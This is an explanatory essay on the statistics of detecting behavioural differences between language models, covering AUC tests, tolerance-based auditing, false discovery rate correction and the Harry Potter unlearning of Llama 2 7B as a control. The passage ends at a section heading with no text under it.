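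Suppose a near-null intervention leaves one real trace, which a judge can use to reach an AUC of 0.51. With 400 judgments, the number Pope and colleagues used for each hypothesis about unlearning, a single test would detect the trace only about 10% of the time. With 100,000 judgments, it would almost always detect it. A researcher with 400 judgments would probably report that the method found no difference, and one with 100,000 would probably report that it found one, although both used the same method on the same models.

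Almost any change to the weights alters some probabilities, so the true difference after a near-null intervention is hardly ever exactly zero. A particular test may still fail to detect it. If a hypothesis concerns politeness and the intervention affected only spelling, for example, the AUC may stay at 0.5 however large the sample. But any difference that does affect the judge's scores will become significant with enough judgments. A significant or non-significant result for a near-null is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the difference and the number of judgments.

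### Testing against a tolerance

One solution is to stop asking whether two models are equal and to ask whether they differ by more than an acceptable amount. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a test of this kind. A scoring program first gives every response a number between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. Let *P* be the distribution of these scores for the base model and *P*′ the distribution for the changed one. The null is then

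*D*(*P*, *P*′) ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance and *D* measures the distance between the two distributions. Setting ε to zero brings back the test of equality.

Each function φ in a set turns a score into a number between −*q* and *q*, with *q* below one half. The distance *D* is the largest gap, across the set, between a function's average for the base model and its average for the changed model. In practice φ is a small neural network.

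The test works like a series of bets against the null. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1. Both models answer the same prompt, receiving scores *b* and *b*′, and the auditor multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / *e*^ε

The network φ learns only from earlier prompts, so it has to predict how the next pair of scores will differ. If the true distance is at most ε, the numerator is on average at most 1 + ε. That is never more than *e*^ε, so the wealth does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the auditor can check after every prompt and stop as soon as it does, without raising the false positive rate above 5%.

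Suppose 5% of the base model's responses and 10% of the changed model's are toxic, and that a toxic response scores 1 and any other scores 0. A well-trained φ multiplies the wealth by about 1.36 when only the changed model's response is toxic and by about 0.64 when only the base model's is. If the two models' responses are independent, the first case occurs about 95 times in 1,000 prompts and the second about 45 times. The wealth reaches 20 after roughly 330 prompts with ε = 0 and after about 560 with ε = 0.0038. If both models gave toxic responses 5% of the time, gains and losses would be equally common and the wealth would shrink, because a 36% gain does not make up for a 36% loss.

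In the same example, if φ can range from −0.4 to 0.4, the distance between the two models is 0.04. Yet even with a tolerance of only 0.01, the wealth tends to shrink, so the test will usually miss a difference four times as large as the tolerance. Richter and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects distances above ε, but the proof assumes that φ learns to make the wealth grow fast enough, which no function in this range can do here. The test is therefore better protected against false alarms than against missed differences when the change is small.

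In their experiments, the test of equality raised false alarms less than 5% of the time when both sets of responses came from the same model with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on five groups of tasks, most of which had nothing to do with toxicity. All five versions became somewhat more toxic. The test flagged all five every time at the lowest tolerances, and flagged fewer as the tolerance rose.

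Richter and colleagues based their tolerance on changes that people already accept. Running Llama 3 with different sampling settings moved its toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038, so they used that as a strict limit. For translation quality they used 0.0072, the distance produced by adding a few examples to the prompt. By contrast, a version of Llama 3 tuned to refuse fewer requests was 0.076 away in toxicity.

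A near-null intervention could supply a tolerance in the same way. A developer who accepts the side effects of one narrow edit could measure their size and check whether the next intervention's side effects are larger. The test of Richter and colleagues needs a score for a behaviour chosen in advance, so it cannot discover unexpected changes on its own. A comparison method can suggest hypotheses about such changes, and the judge's score for each hypothesis is the kind of score the test needs. If hypotheses about an acceptable intervention reached an AUC of 0.55, a researcher could test later hypotheses against 0.55 instead of 0.5. With 400 judgments and a single test at the 5% level, a hypothesis would then need an AUC of about 0.60 to pass, instead of about 0.55.

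## How a candidate difference is checked against chance

To interpret an AUC of 0.55 or 0.60, researchers need to know how often chance would produce one that high. Pope and colleagues included that calculation in their comparison method, which they applied to a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget the Harry Potter novels. They propose one hypothesis for each group of related prompts, test it on new responses, and require stronger evidence to account for the number of hypotheses.

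### From prompts to scores

Pope and colleagues use three prompt banks. Persona contains 1,000 statements for each of 135 traits and attitudes, such as agreeableness, and the model is asked whether it would say each one. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Amazon BOLD has 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia for the model to finish.

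The first step is to group the prompts into contexts. Persona's 135 categories already serve as contexts. For the other two banks, an embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups nearby vectors into 15 contexts for TruthfulQA and 50 for BOLD. Without this grouping, one model's sample could happen to be mostly about religion and the other's mostly about sport, and a summariser might report that difference in topic as a difference in interests. Grouping also favours hypotheses that hold across many related prompts over ones that describe a single odd response.

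Both models then respond to the same prompts with the same settings, so that a difference in settings isn't mistaken for a difference between the models. The settings are a temperature of 1, a rule that excludes the least likely words, and a limit of 112 tokens (words or pieces of words). Pope and colleagues made one exception, for a model trained to reason before it responds. They allowed it up to 196 extra tokens for reasoning, which they deleted afterwards. Some reasoning probably remained in the responses, because one of the resulting hypotheses refers to a stray end-of-reasoning marker.

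Next, the researchers divide each context's prompts into two sets, one for proposing a hypothesis and one for testing it. GPT-5 reads 20 responses per model from the first set and describes how they differ, using at most 100 words and focusing more on content than style. It sees the models only as "Model 1" and "Model 2", so it cannot guess the difference from the kind of intervention. Its instructions are worded as if a difference exists, so the later steps have to remove false hypotheses.

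The discriminator, a cheaper open model called Qwen3-Next, receives the hypothesis and one prompt and response from the second set, without a label showing which model wrote the response. It scores the response from 0 (definitely Model 2) to 100 (definitely Model 1). Using new responses guards against chance patterns in the original 40, and scoring one response at a time rules out a preference for whichever text comes first.

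### From scores to a p-value

Suppose the judge scores three responses from each model. Model 1's responses get 80, 60 and 40, and Model 2's get 70, 30 and 20. There are nine ways to pair a response from Model 1 with one from Model 2, and the Model 1 response scores higher in seven of them. The AUC is therefore 7/9, or 0.78.

The Mann–Whitney test uses the same count, called *U*, and counts a tie as half. If the models behave identically, any three of the six scores are equally likely to belong to Model 1. Of the 20 possible assignments, four give a count of seven or more, so the p-value is 4/20, or 0.20. This is the label shuffle described earlier, but with every possible assignment included. The test uses only the order of the scores, so the result doesn't depend on whether the judge uses the whole scale or stays between 40 and 60.

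With hundreds of scores, listing every assignment is impractical, but under the null the AUC closely follows a normal distribution around 0.5. For *m* responses from one model and *n* from the other, its variance is (*m* + *n* + 1)/(12*mn*). With *N* judgments, half from each model, the exact form of the earlier approximation 1/√(3*N*) is

SE = √((*N* + 1) / (3*N*²))

For *N* = 400 this is √(401/480,000), or about 0.029. Pope and colleagues used fewer judgments for interventions that they expected to change more:

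| Judgments per hypothesis | Where they used it | Standard error | AUC needed for p = 0.05 in a single test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | Personas added by prompt | 0.065 | 0.607 |
| 120 | Training on another model's reasoning | 0.053 | 0.587 |
| 200 | Editing ten facts | 0.041 | 0.567 |
| 400 | Unlearning | 0.029 | 0.548 |

In the unlearning runs on BOLD, the weakest hypothesis to pass had an average AUC of 0.569. That is 0.069 above chance, or 2.39 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.0085. A judge that tends to give round-number scores will produce many ties, which make the true standard error slightly smaller. If the 400 scores were spread evenly over only ten values, the standard error would shrink by about 0.5%.

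The null hypothesis is that both sets of scores have the same distribution, which is stricter than requiring an AUC of 0.5. If the judge gave every response from Model 2 a score of 50 and each response from Model 1 either 0 or 100 with equal probability, the true AUC would be 0.5, but a single test at the 5% level would give a significant result about 11% of the time. Identical models cannot cause this problem, but an intervention that makes responses more erratic could, probably in a milder form.

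### Correcting for the number of hypotheses

A p-value of 0.0085 is fairly strong evidence for one hypothesis chosen in advance. But if researchers test 50 hypotheses about identical models, the smallest p-value will be 0.0085 or less about 35% of the time.

Methods that use language models to search for patterns can report many false ones if they don't apply a statistical correction. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, used several uncorrected methods to look for regularities in a single model's behaviour, such as how often its summaries exceed a certain length. The false discovery rates ranged from 40% to 95%.

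Pope and colleagues use the standard correction from Benjamini and Hochberg's *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995). Researchers sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compare the *i*-th with (*i*/*m*) × *q*, where *q* is the false discovery rate they will accept. They find the largest *i* at which the p-value is no higher than its limit. That hypothesis passes, as does every hypothesis with a smaller p-value.

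With 50 hypotheses and *q* = 0.05, the limit for the *i*-th p-value is *i* × 0.001. Suppose a run produces these values:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.002 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0034 | 0.003 | No |
| 4 to 9 | 0.0036 to 0.0079 | 0.004 to 0.009 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.0085 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 11 | 0.0140 | 0.011 | No |
| 12 to 50 | 0.0190 and above | 0.012 to 0.050 | No |

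Ten hypotheses pass, with an effective cut-off of p = 0.01. The third passes even though its p-value exceeds its own limit, because the tenth p-value is within its limit. The reasoning behind the rule is that 50 true nulls would on average produce at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 p-values below the cut-off, which is 5% of the ten that pass.

A hypothesis with an AUC of 0.569 therefore passes only because nine others are at least as strong. If it were the strongest of the 50, it would need a p-value of 0.001 or less, which at 400 judgments means an AUC of about 0.589. A lone finding among Persona's 135 hypotheses would need an AUC of 0.598.

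Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate the same point with a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The difference in deaths had the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a cut-off of 0.0033 for every outcome, so the difference in deaths is not significant. Under the new rule, the cut-off for the fourth-smallest p-value is 0.0133, which makes the difference significant.

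The cut-off also depends on which hypotheses are corrected together. Pope and colleagues apply the rule to each prompt bank separately. If they combined the 200 hypotheses from all three banks and ten passed, the cut-off would be 0.0025 instead of 0.01, and a hypothesis with 400 judgments would need an AUC of about 0.581 to pass.

### What happens when every null is true

The false discovery rate is the average of *V*/*R*, where *R* is the number of hypotheses that pass and *V* is the number of those that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg count this fraction as zero when nothing passes. If the two models are identical, every hypothesis that passes is false, so the fraction is 1 whenever anything passes. Its average is then the probability that at least one hypothesis passes. Keeping the false discovery rate at or below 5% therefore gives a run that compares identical models on one prompt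 bank at most a 5% chance of producing any validated hypothesis.

With two independent tests of identical models, at least one hypothesis passes the correction if either p-value is 0.025 or less, or if both are 0.05 or less. The first condition has probability 1 − 0.975², or 0.049375. The second adds only the case where both p-values lie between 0.025 and 0.05, which has probability 0.025², or 0.000625. The total is exactly 0.05, and it stays at 0.05 for any number of independent tests. Without any correction, 50 independent tests of identical models would produce at least one false finding 92% of the time.

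Under these conditions, with many independent tests, about nine in ten of the runs that produce any false alarms would contain only one falsely validated hypothesis, and a run would practically never contain ten.

However, the 5% applies to each run. Pope and colleagues tested every intervention on three prompt banks and repeated each comparison three times. With identical models, the chance of at least one validated hypothesis would be about 14% over three independent runs and 37% over nine. According to *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001), correcting each bank separately normally also controls the combined false discovery rate, except when every null hypothesis is true. A negative control tries to create that situation.

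### Dependence between hypotheses

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to a form of positive dependence in which a high value on one test never makes high values on the others less likely. Normally distributed test statistics with no negative correlations meet this condition.

For any other kind of dependence, the error rate is at most *q* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*). With 50 hypotheses the sum is about 4.5, so in the worst case a comparison of identical models would produce a validated hypothesis in about 22% of runs instead of 5%. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the distribution that reaches this bound "quite bizarre". Researchers can protect against every kind of dependence by dividing *q* by the same sum. In the example above, the cut-off for ten findings would fall from 0.01 to 0.0022, and a finding would need an AUC of about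 0.582 to meet it.

Pope and colleagues' tests look close to independent when the models are identical, because each context has its own hypothesis and its own new responses. The wording of later hypotheses does depend on earlier results. After the first ten hypotheses, a language model periodically summarises the themes that have already passed a provisional test, and GPT-5 is told to look for something else. The later p-values still keep the same distribution, because no hypothesis GPT-5 proposes can separate new responses from identical models better than chance.

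Testing several hypotheses on the same responses could make their results depend on each other. Two versions of one idea would tend to pass or fail together, which is positive dependence. Two hypotheses that gave opposite accounts of the models would have negatively correlated scores, which the 2001 proof does not cover. For two normally distributed statistics, though, Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the resulting increase in error as very small at the usual thresholds.

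Madras and colleagues avoid the question by using a rule that holds under any dependence between tests. It uses e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 when the null is true, like the wealth in the betting test of Richter and colleagues. For ten of 50 hypotheses to pass at 5%, the tenth-largest e-value must be at least 50/(10 × 0.05), or 100. One valid way to convert a p-value to an e-value is 0.5/√*p*, which turns 0.0085 into 5.4. Reaching 100 would take a p-value of 0.000025, or an AUC of about 0.617 at 400 judgments. Madras and colleagues used a less demanding version of the rule with a 10% target, which brought the false discovery rates down to around that target but lost 36% of the true discoveries, on average, for the same number of queries. That seems a large loss for a method whose tests are already nearly independent.

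### Many responses to one prompt

A more serious assumption is that the 400 judgments of each hypothesis are independent. Pope and colleagues generally collect one response per prompt from each model. TruthfulQA has only about 54 questions per context, which is too few for that, so they collected 20 to 100 responses to each question.

Responses to the same prompt share its topic and difficulty, so their scores tend to be similar. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the usual formula for the effect on precision:

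DEFF = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

DEFF is the design effect, *n* is the average number of responses per prompt, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between prompts. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts and measured ρ at 0.171. The design effect was 5.15, so the responses were as informative as about 1,716 independent ones, and the confidence intervals were roughly 2.3 times too narrow.

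Suppose a researcher mistakenly gave the two models different prompts, ten per model, with 20 responses to each prompt. With the same ρ, the design effect would be 4.2, and the true standard error of the AUC would be about 0.060 instead of 0.029. A single test at the 5% level would then give a false positive for identical models about 21% of the time.

Pope and colleagues give both models the same prompts, which changes the result. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues studied the equivalent design in neuroscience, where researchers treat some cells from each animal and leave others untreated (*Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, 2015). In their simulations, if the animals differed only in their average level, ignoring this made real effects harder to detect. If the treatment's effect also differed from animal to animal, ignoring that could raise the false positive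 rate from 5% to between 20% and 50%.

Identical models belong to the first case, because a difficult question shifts both models' scores equally and there is no effect that could vary from question to question. The 5% limit should hold on TruthfulQA too, as long as the two models' responses come from the same questions in similar numbers.

A near-null intervention can belong to the second case. The changed model might respond a little more vaguely than the base model to one question and a little less vaguely to the next, with no average difference over the whole context. Suppose the AUC on single questions varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the researchers hold out 27 of the 54 questions. The average over those 27 will differ from 0.5 by about 0.02 just from the choice of questions. A single test at the 5% level would be significant about 9% of the time with 400 judgments,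 and about 18% of the time with 2,000 judgments on the same questions. The difference would be real for those 27 questions, but the hypothesis would not hold for other questions on the same topic. This error becomes more common with more responses to the same questions and less common with more questions.

One remedy is to average the scores for each question and then compare the two models question by question. Another is to estimate uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related responses instead of single ones, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a stricter standard, treating a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one unit. This might matter for Persona, where the 1,000 statements in a category all express one trait and some are probably close to paraphrases.

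These remedies work less well with few prompts. According to *GYROval*, the usual corrections for grouped data need about 50 groups, and with 11 to 20 groups a nominal 5% test has a true error rate of 8% to 12%. Using about half of a TruthfulQA context's questions for testing leaves fewer than 30 groups.

### Within-context and cross-context AUC

Pope and colleagues report two AUCs for each validated hypothesis. The within-context AUC uses new responses from the context that suggested the hypothesis, and it alone determines whether the hypothesis passes. For the cross-context AUC, the discriminator applies the same hypothesis to responses from other contexts in the same prompt bank.

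A large gap between a hypothesis's AUC within its own context and its AUC elsewhere indicates that the difference depends on the topic. After Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in a model, including one about the capital of Albania, one hypothesis from BOLD was that the edited model described entertainers as political figures. Its AUC was 0.877 within its context and 0.555 elsewhere. For a model trained on another model's reasoning, a hypothesis about step-by-step analysis of the prompt had a higher AUC elsewhere (0.952) than in its own context (0.919).

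The cross-context AUC also avoids a bias. A hypothesis passes only if its within-context AUC is high, so the within-context AUCs of validated hypotheses tend to overstate the true differences. A hypothesis about identical models that passed by chance on BOLD would have a within-context AUC of at least about 0.589, but its expected AUC on other contexts would be 0.5. Pope and colleagues do not use the cross-context AUC as a second test, which would reject real differences that appear in only one context.

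### Hypotheses that point the wrong way

A hypothesis can help the judge separate the models and still attribute the behaviour to the wrong one. If GPT-5 writes that Model 1 is more accurate when Model 2 actually is, the judge will give Model 2's accurate responses the higher scores, and the AUC will fall below 0.5. Pope and colleagues found this sometimes happened on TruthfulQA, where GPT-5 described the kinds of error each model made but left unclear which was more reliable.

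The test is one-sided and counts only AUCs above 0.5 as evidence. At 400 judgments, an AUC of 0.40 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.0005 but a one-sided p-value of 0.9997, so the hypothesis fails. This is sensible because the method reports each hypothesis as a sentence, and a sentence that described the difference backwards would mislead readers. The test is also more sensitive in the intended direction, since a single one-sided test requires an AUC of 0.548 and a two-sided test would require 0.557. However, a count of validated hypotheses can miss a real difference that GPT-5 detected but described backwards. Researchers running a near-null comparison should therefore look for AUCs far below 0.5 as well.

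### What "validated" means

Pope and colleagues call a hypothesis validated if GPT-5 finds it a plausible description of the examples and the discriminator can use it to predict which model wrote new responses. They warn that some clauses in a validated hypothesis may not accurately explain why the models differ.

Suppose a hypothesis states that Model 1 gives names and dates, while Model 2 is vague and often mentions horses. If Model 2 is vaguer, the judge can reach a high AUC even when neither model mentions horses in the new responses. The method encourages compound hypotheses like this because each extra clue may help the judge. A language model later sorts the validated hypotheses into themes, and these themes are not tested further.

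Shortening a hypothesis gives some idea of which clauses matter. One hypothesis about the model trained on another model's reasoning came from prompts about narcissism and had an AUC of 0.900. The researchers wrote a much shorter version that reached 0.746, so some of the details they cut had helped the judge. Shortening another hypothesis, about human monitoring of AI, raised its AUC from 0.730 to 0.789, but with 120 judgments a rise of that size could be due to chance.

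## How much the Harry Potter unlearning changed the model

Pope and colleagues treat the Harry Potter unlearning as an intervention that should change little outside its target. To check this, researchers need evidence that does not come from the comparison method. Otherwise they would use the same finding of no differences to argue both that the change was small and that the method does not produce false differences. The independent evidence suggests that the model's general abilities barely changed, but that it now writes fewer specific details about some subjects close to Harry Potter, and perhaps about other subjects.

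### Training the model on altered labels

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, wanted Llama 2 7B to behave as though it had never seen the Harry Potter novels. The original training had taken more than 184,000 GPU-hours, too many to repeat without the novels, so they used a method that took about one GPU-hour.

Training the model on the books while penalising correct predictions, to make it forget them, has two problems. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", the penalty mainly damages the model's grasp of the phrase "my name is". And if the penalty makes "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model predicts "Hermione" instead. Eldan and Russinovich therefore needed a substitute for each word in the books. They used the word that a model unfamiliar with the books would have predicted, which they call the generic prediction.

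To find it, they first did the opposite of unlearning. They trained a copy of the model further on the novels, together with synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopaedia-style entries about them. This "reinforced" model turns almost any text towards Harry Potter. It completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even if nothing else in the prompt refers to the books. Words that became more likely after the extra training are probably specific to the books, so the formula for generic predictions marks them down:

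*g* = *b* − α × max(0, *r* − *b*)

Here *b* and *r* are the scores that the original and reinforced models give to a possible next word, before conversion to probabilities, and *g* is the resulting generic score. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a score of 10 and "Tom" a score of 6, and the extra training raises "Ron" to 12 but leaves "Tom" unchanged. The generic score for "Ron" is 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, while "Tom" stays at 6, so "Tom" becomes the generic prediction.

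The formula can fail if the extra training favours another name from the books. For example, if the training raises the score for "Hermione" from 9 to 11 and lowers the score for "Ron" from 10 to 9.5, the formula gives "Hermione" a generic score of −1 but leaves "Ron" at 10, so "Ron" still comes first.

Eldan and Russinovich therefore also replaced the names. They gave GPT-4 passages from the Harry Potter books and asked it to list expressions specific to the books, with an ordinary substitute for each. In the resulting dictionary of about 1,500 terms, "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" becomes "Skyball" and "Harry" becomes "Jon". They ran the original model on the text with these substitutions made and used its scores as *b* in the formula.

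Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the unaltered text, using the highest-scoring generic word at each position as the correct answer. In one passage the label for "Harry" is "Jack", and the label for "wands" is "gaze". The model learns to continue a story about Hogwarts as if it were about some other school. But a sentence such as "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'" would teach the model to finish with "Jon". To avoid this, they excluded every appearance of a replaced term after the first in each block of text from the training.

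About 150 training steps were enough for the unlearning. After 120 steps, the probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" had fallen from 22% to practically zero, and the probability of "the" had risen from 9% to 57%.

### Why other names might be affected

All of the fine-tuning text was about Harry Potter, so the training included no examples of text that the forgetting should leave unaffected. The dictionary also contains ordinary first names. A model that has learned to avoid specific continuations after "Harry" might do the same in a sentence about Harry Truman.

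The unlearned model also invents facts instead of admitting ignorance. When asked who Harry Potter is, it describes him as a British actor, writer and director, and it places Snape in the television series *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*. The fine-tuning rewards any fluent continuation that avoids the books, whether or not it is true. If this behavior spread to other names, the model would describe real people more vaguely or invent details about them more often.

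The labels could also affect text unrelated to names. Most words in a novel are ordinary, and for these the label is usually the word to which the original model already gave the highest probability. Training on these labels raises that probability further, which would tend to make the model's writing blander.

These mechanisms are plausible, but they do not show how large the side effects are. Eldan and Russinovich warn that their method may remove knowledge of more than the books, such as the Wikipedia article about them. They assume that further training on related text could easily restore what was lost.

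### Benchmark scores

Eldan and Russinovich tested the model on seven standard benchmarks before and after unlearning. The scores in their main comparison match those they give for 80 training steps, and they also report scores for 120 steps.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original | 80 steps | 120 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science questions | 0.439 | 0.416 | 0.414 |
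| ARC-Easy | Easier school science questions | 0.744 | 0.728 | 0.724 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 0.807 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 0.577 | 0.560 | 0.557 |
| OpenBookQA | Applying elementary science facts | 0.338 | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 0.767 | 0.762 | 0.760 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.663 | 0.665 | 0.657 |

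After 80 steps, six of the seven scores had fallen slightly, and the average had dropped by one percentage point. After 120 steps, all seven were lower, and the average had dropped by 1.4 points. If unlearning had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, at least six of the seven would fall about 6% of the time.

The largest fall was 2.3 points on ARC-Challenge, but that benchmark has only 1,172 questions, so the fall is just over one standard error and is not clear evidence of damage. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so its smaller fall of 1.7 points is about 2.4 standard errors. These calculations treat the two models' scores as independent, but both models answered the same questions, so the true standard errors are probably smaller and the evidence of a real decline somewhat stronger.

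Much of this decline may have been avoidable. After 20 steps, Eldan and Russinovich's main measure of familiarity with the books had fallen by 86%, from 0.290 to 0.040, while the average benchmark score had not changed. All of the fall in the average came in the next 100 steps, which reduced familiarity to 0.007. A researcher who wanted a near-null intervention might do better to stop at 20 steps.

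In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) repeated the method on Llama 2 7B and found even less damage. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell from 0.577 to 0.575, and perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 11.60 to 11.30 (lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better). The perplexity result is some evidence against a broad loss of factual knowledge, although perplexity averages over every word and most words in an article are not facts.

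The result depends on the model and the method. The same technique raised the perplexity of OPT-2.7B, an older, smaller model, from 14.3 to 26.4. Gradient ascent is essentially the penalty that Eldan and Russinovich had rejected. When To and Le used it on Llama 2 7B, perplexity became effectively infinite and average accuracy fell to 0.387.

The model chooses between given answers in all seven of the original benchmarks, so they would not show whether its own writing had become vaguer or less accurate. They also do not cover attitudes or personality.

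Pope and colleagues ran a fixed test of attitudes that does not involve their comparison method. They measured the probability that each model would answer "Yes" rather than "No" when asked about statements expressing a trait. After unlearning, the model's agreement with utilitarian statements fell by 8.9 percentage points, whereas editing ten facts in another model moved agreement by about 1.5 points on average. Utilitarian statements are one of 135 categories, and Pope and colleagues chose them as an example of a moderate change, so most categories probably moved less. Random sampling did not cause the shift, because the test uses the models' probabilities directly. Nothing in the novels obviously explains it, and it may only reflect a change in how the model handles yes/no questions.

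### Retained knowledge and losses in related subjects

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the released model more thoroughly in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They began with Eldan and Russinovich's Familiarity measure, in which GPT-4 grades whether a model's completions reveal knowledge of the books. The unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original.

The two models differed little on trivia about the books. Lynch and colleagues tested them on 1,239 questions written by GPT-4. The unlearned model did almost as well as the original when choosing between two answers, and did better when writing short answers. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from each model's internal activity. On the easier questions, the classifiers worked equally well for both models.

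The two measures differ because a model can choose between A and B without writing any of the words that the training taught it to avoid. The unlearning seems to have changed what the model writes much more than what it knows. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books brought its Familiarity close to the original's, which supports this interpretation. The more recent *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* similarly reports that minimal fine-tuning restores a model's original behaviour, and concludes that unlearning suppresses information rather than erasing it. It also warns that accuracy and perplexity can be misleading measures of what a model has forgotten.

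When the unlearned model is used as a negative control, a comparison method could correctly report that the model avoids specific terms, even if it still has the underlying knowledge.

Lynch and colleagues also looked for losses in five related subjects: English mythology, the production of the Harry Potter films, *Dungeons & Dragons*, *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Wizard of Oz*. Familiarity fell in four of the five and did not change in the other. They single out the losses in English mythology and film production as significant. Knowledge of the films' production is partly knowledge of Harry Potter, so the loss in English mythology is better evidence of a side effect.

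Each subject had only 45 to 50 prompts. With 50 prompts, a Familiarity score of 0.3 could have a standard error of up to 0.065, so a modest fall in any one subject might be due to the choice of prompts. Falls in four of the five subjects are harder to explain that way. A lower score also does not prove that the model lost knowledge. Completions score higher when they mention names and details absent from the prompt, so a model that had only become vaguer would also score lower.

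These results suggest that the unlearning is more likely to be near-null on Pope and colleagues' Persona prompts than on BOLD, where a comparison method might find real traces of it. The Persona prompts mostly concern values and character, which seem remote from the novels, while BOLD's sentence openings depend much more on specific names and facts.

### Side effects of other unlearning

Unlearning can do much more damage outside its target than it seems to have done here. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, removed hazardous knowledge, such as information useful for making biological weapons, from three models. They used a different unlearning method, called RMU, and then tested the models on exam questions in many subjects. For Llama 3 8B, some of the results were:

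| Subject | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional medicine | 74.6% | 25.7% |
| Medical genetics | 82.0% | 58.0% |
| Virology | 51.8% | 28.3% |
| Professional law | 49.0% | 41.9% |
| College chemistry | 45.0% | 39.0% |

The model's score in professional medicine fell almost to the level of guessing on four-option questions. It fell about twice as far as the score in virology, a subject much closer to the target. In another model, Zephyr 7B, the same procedure lowered scores by only 9 points in professional medicine but by 21 in computer security. An intervention's aim therefore does not reliably predict its side effects, even when researchers use the same method on models of similar size.

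Kassem and colleagues wanted to predict such losses without exam questions. Their tool, MNEME, trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on the two models' internal activity. It then has a language model describe the features that changed, and matches the descriptions to exam subjects. They report 92% accuracy for Llama 3 8B and 96% for a smaller Llama model.

This accuracy is the share of damaged subjects that MNEME flagged. It ignores undamaged subjects flagged by mistake, so a tool that flagged every subject would score 100%. Choosing subjects by coin flip scored 47%. Kassem and colleagues do not report how often MNEME flagged undamaged subjects in the unlearning experiments, so the results show that it can find real side effects but not that it avoids false alarms. The Harry Potter model could be a useful test of this.

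Unlearning can also leave traces that exam scores miss. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found persistent "fingerprints" of unlearning in language models' behaviour and internal activity, even when the prompts were unrelated to the forgotten material. Their classifier could tell from responses to such prompts, with over 90% accuracy, whether a model had undergone unlearning. Deepak, Mou and colleagues, in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, warn of a related privacy risk in which an outsider infers what a developer removed even though the model no longer reveals it.

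These findings may not apply to the Harry Potter model, since the strength of the traces probably depends on the unlearning method. But they are a reason not to assume that unrelated prompts will produce no difference. A classifier trained on labelled examples can use any regularity in the responses, including slight shifts in how often common words appear, whereas Pope and colleagues' method can use only differences that a short description captures. A classifier could therefore easily tell apart two models that are near-null for their method.

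A newer approach to unlearning might provide a cleaner control. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a separate component, called a sink, for knowledge of the Harry Potter books. With the sink switched off, the model predicted Harry Potter text about as well as a model retrained without the books. Given the opening words of the first novel, it wrote a coherent continuation that didn't refer to the series. Comparing this model with the sink on and off would avoid the side effects of further fine-tuning, but researchers would still need to check that switching off the sink doesn't change the model's predictions on unrelated text.

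### The choice of parent model

All of this evidence concerns the unlearned model and its direct parent. Meta released Llama 2 7B in two versions, a plain one that continues text and a chat version trained further to act as an assistant. Eldan and Russinovich started from the chat version, Llama-2-7b-chat-hf. The differences between their model and the plain version would include everything that Meta's chat training changed, so that comparison would be far from null.

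This mistake is easy to make because Eldan and Russinovich's abstract refers only to "the Llama2-7b model", and the name of the released model, Llama2-7b-WhoIsHarryPotter, does not include "chat".

Pope and colleagues describe the parent model in their comparison as "a base model Llama2-7B", citing the paper that introduced both the chat-trained version and the version without chat training. Many researchers use "base model" to mean the latter, but Pope and colleagues also use it for whichever model comes before an intervention, so it is unclear from their description which version they used.

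Pope and colleagues probably used the chat version. Their method validated no hypotheses on Persona, where a chat model and a base model should be easy to tell apart. They also report in their summary of the BOLD results that the original model sometimes corrects a false premise or declines to answer, which is more typical of a chat model. This inference relies only on the comparison method's ability to find large differences, which they tested separately on known differences. Anyone repeating the comparison can remove the doubt by using Llama-2-7b-chat-hf as the parent and reporting its full name.

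## What the comparison method found on the unlearned model

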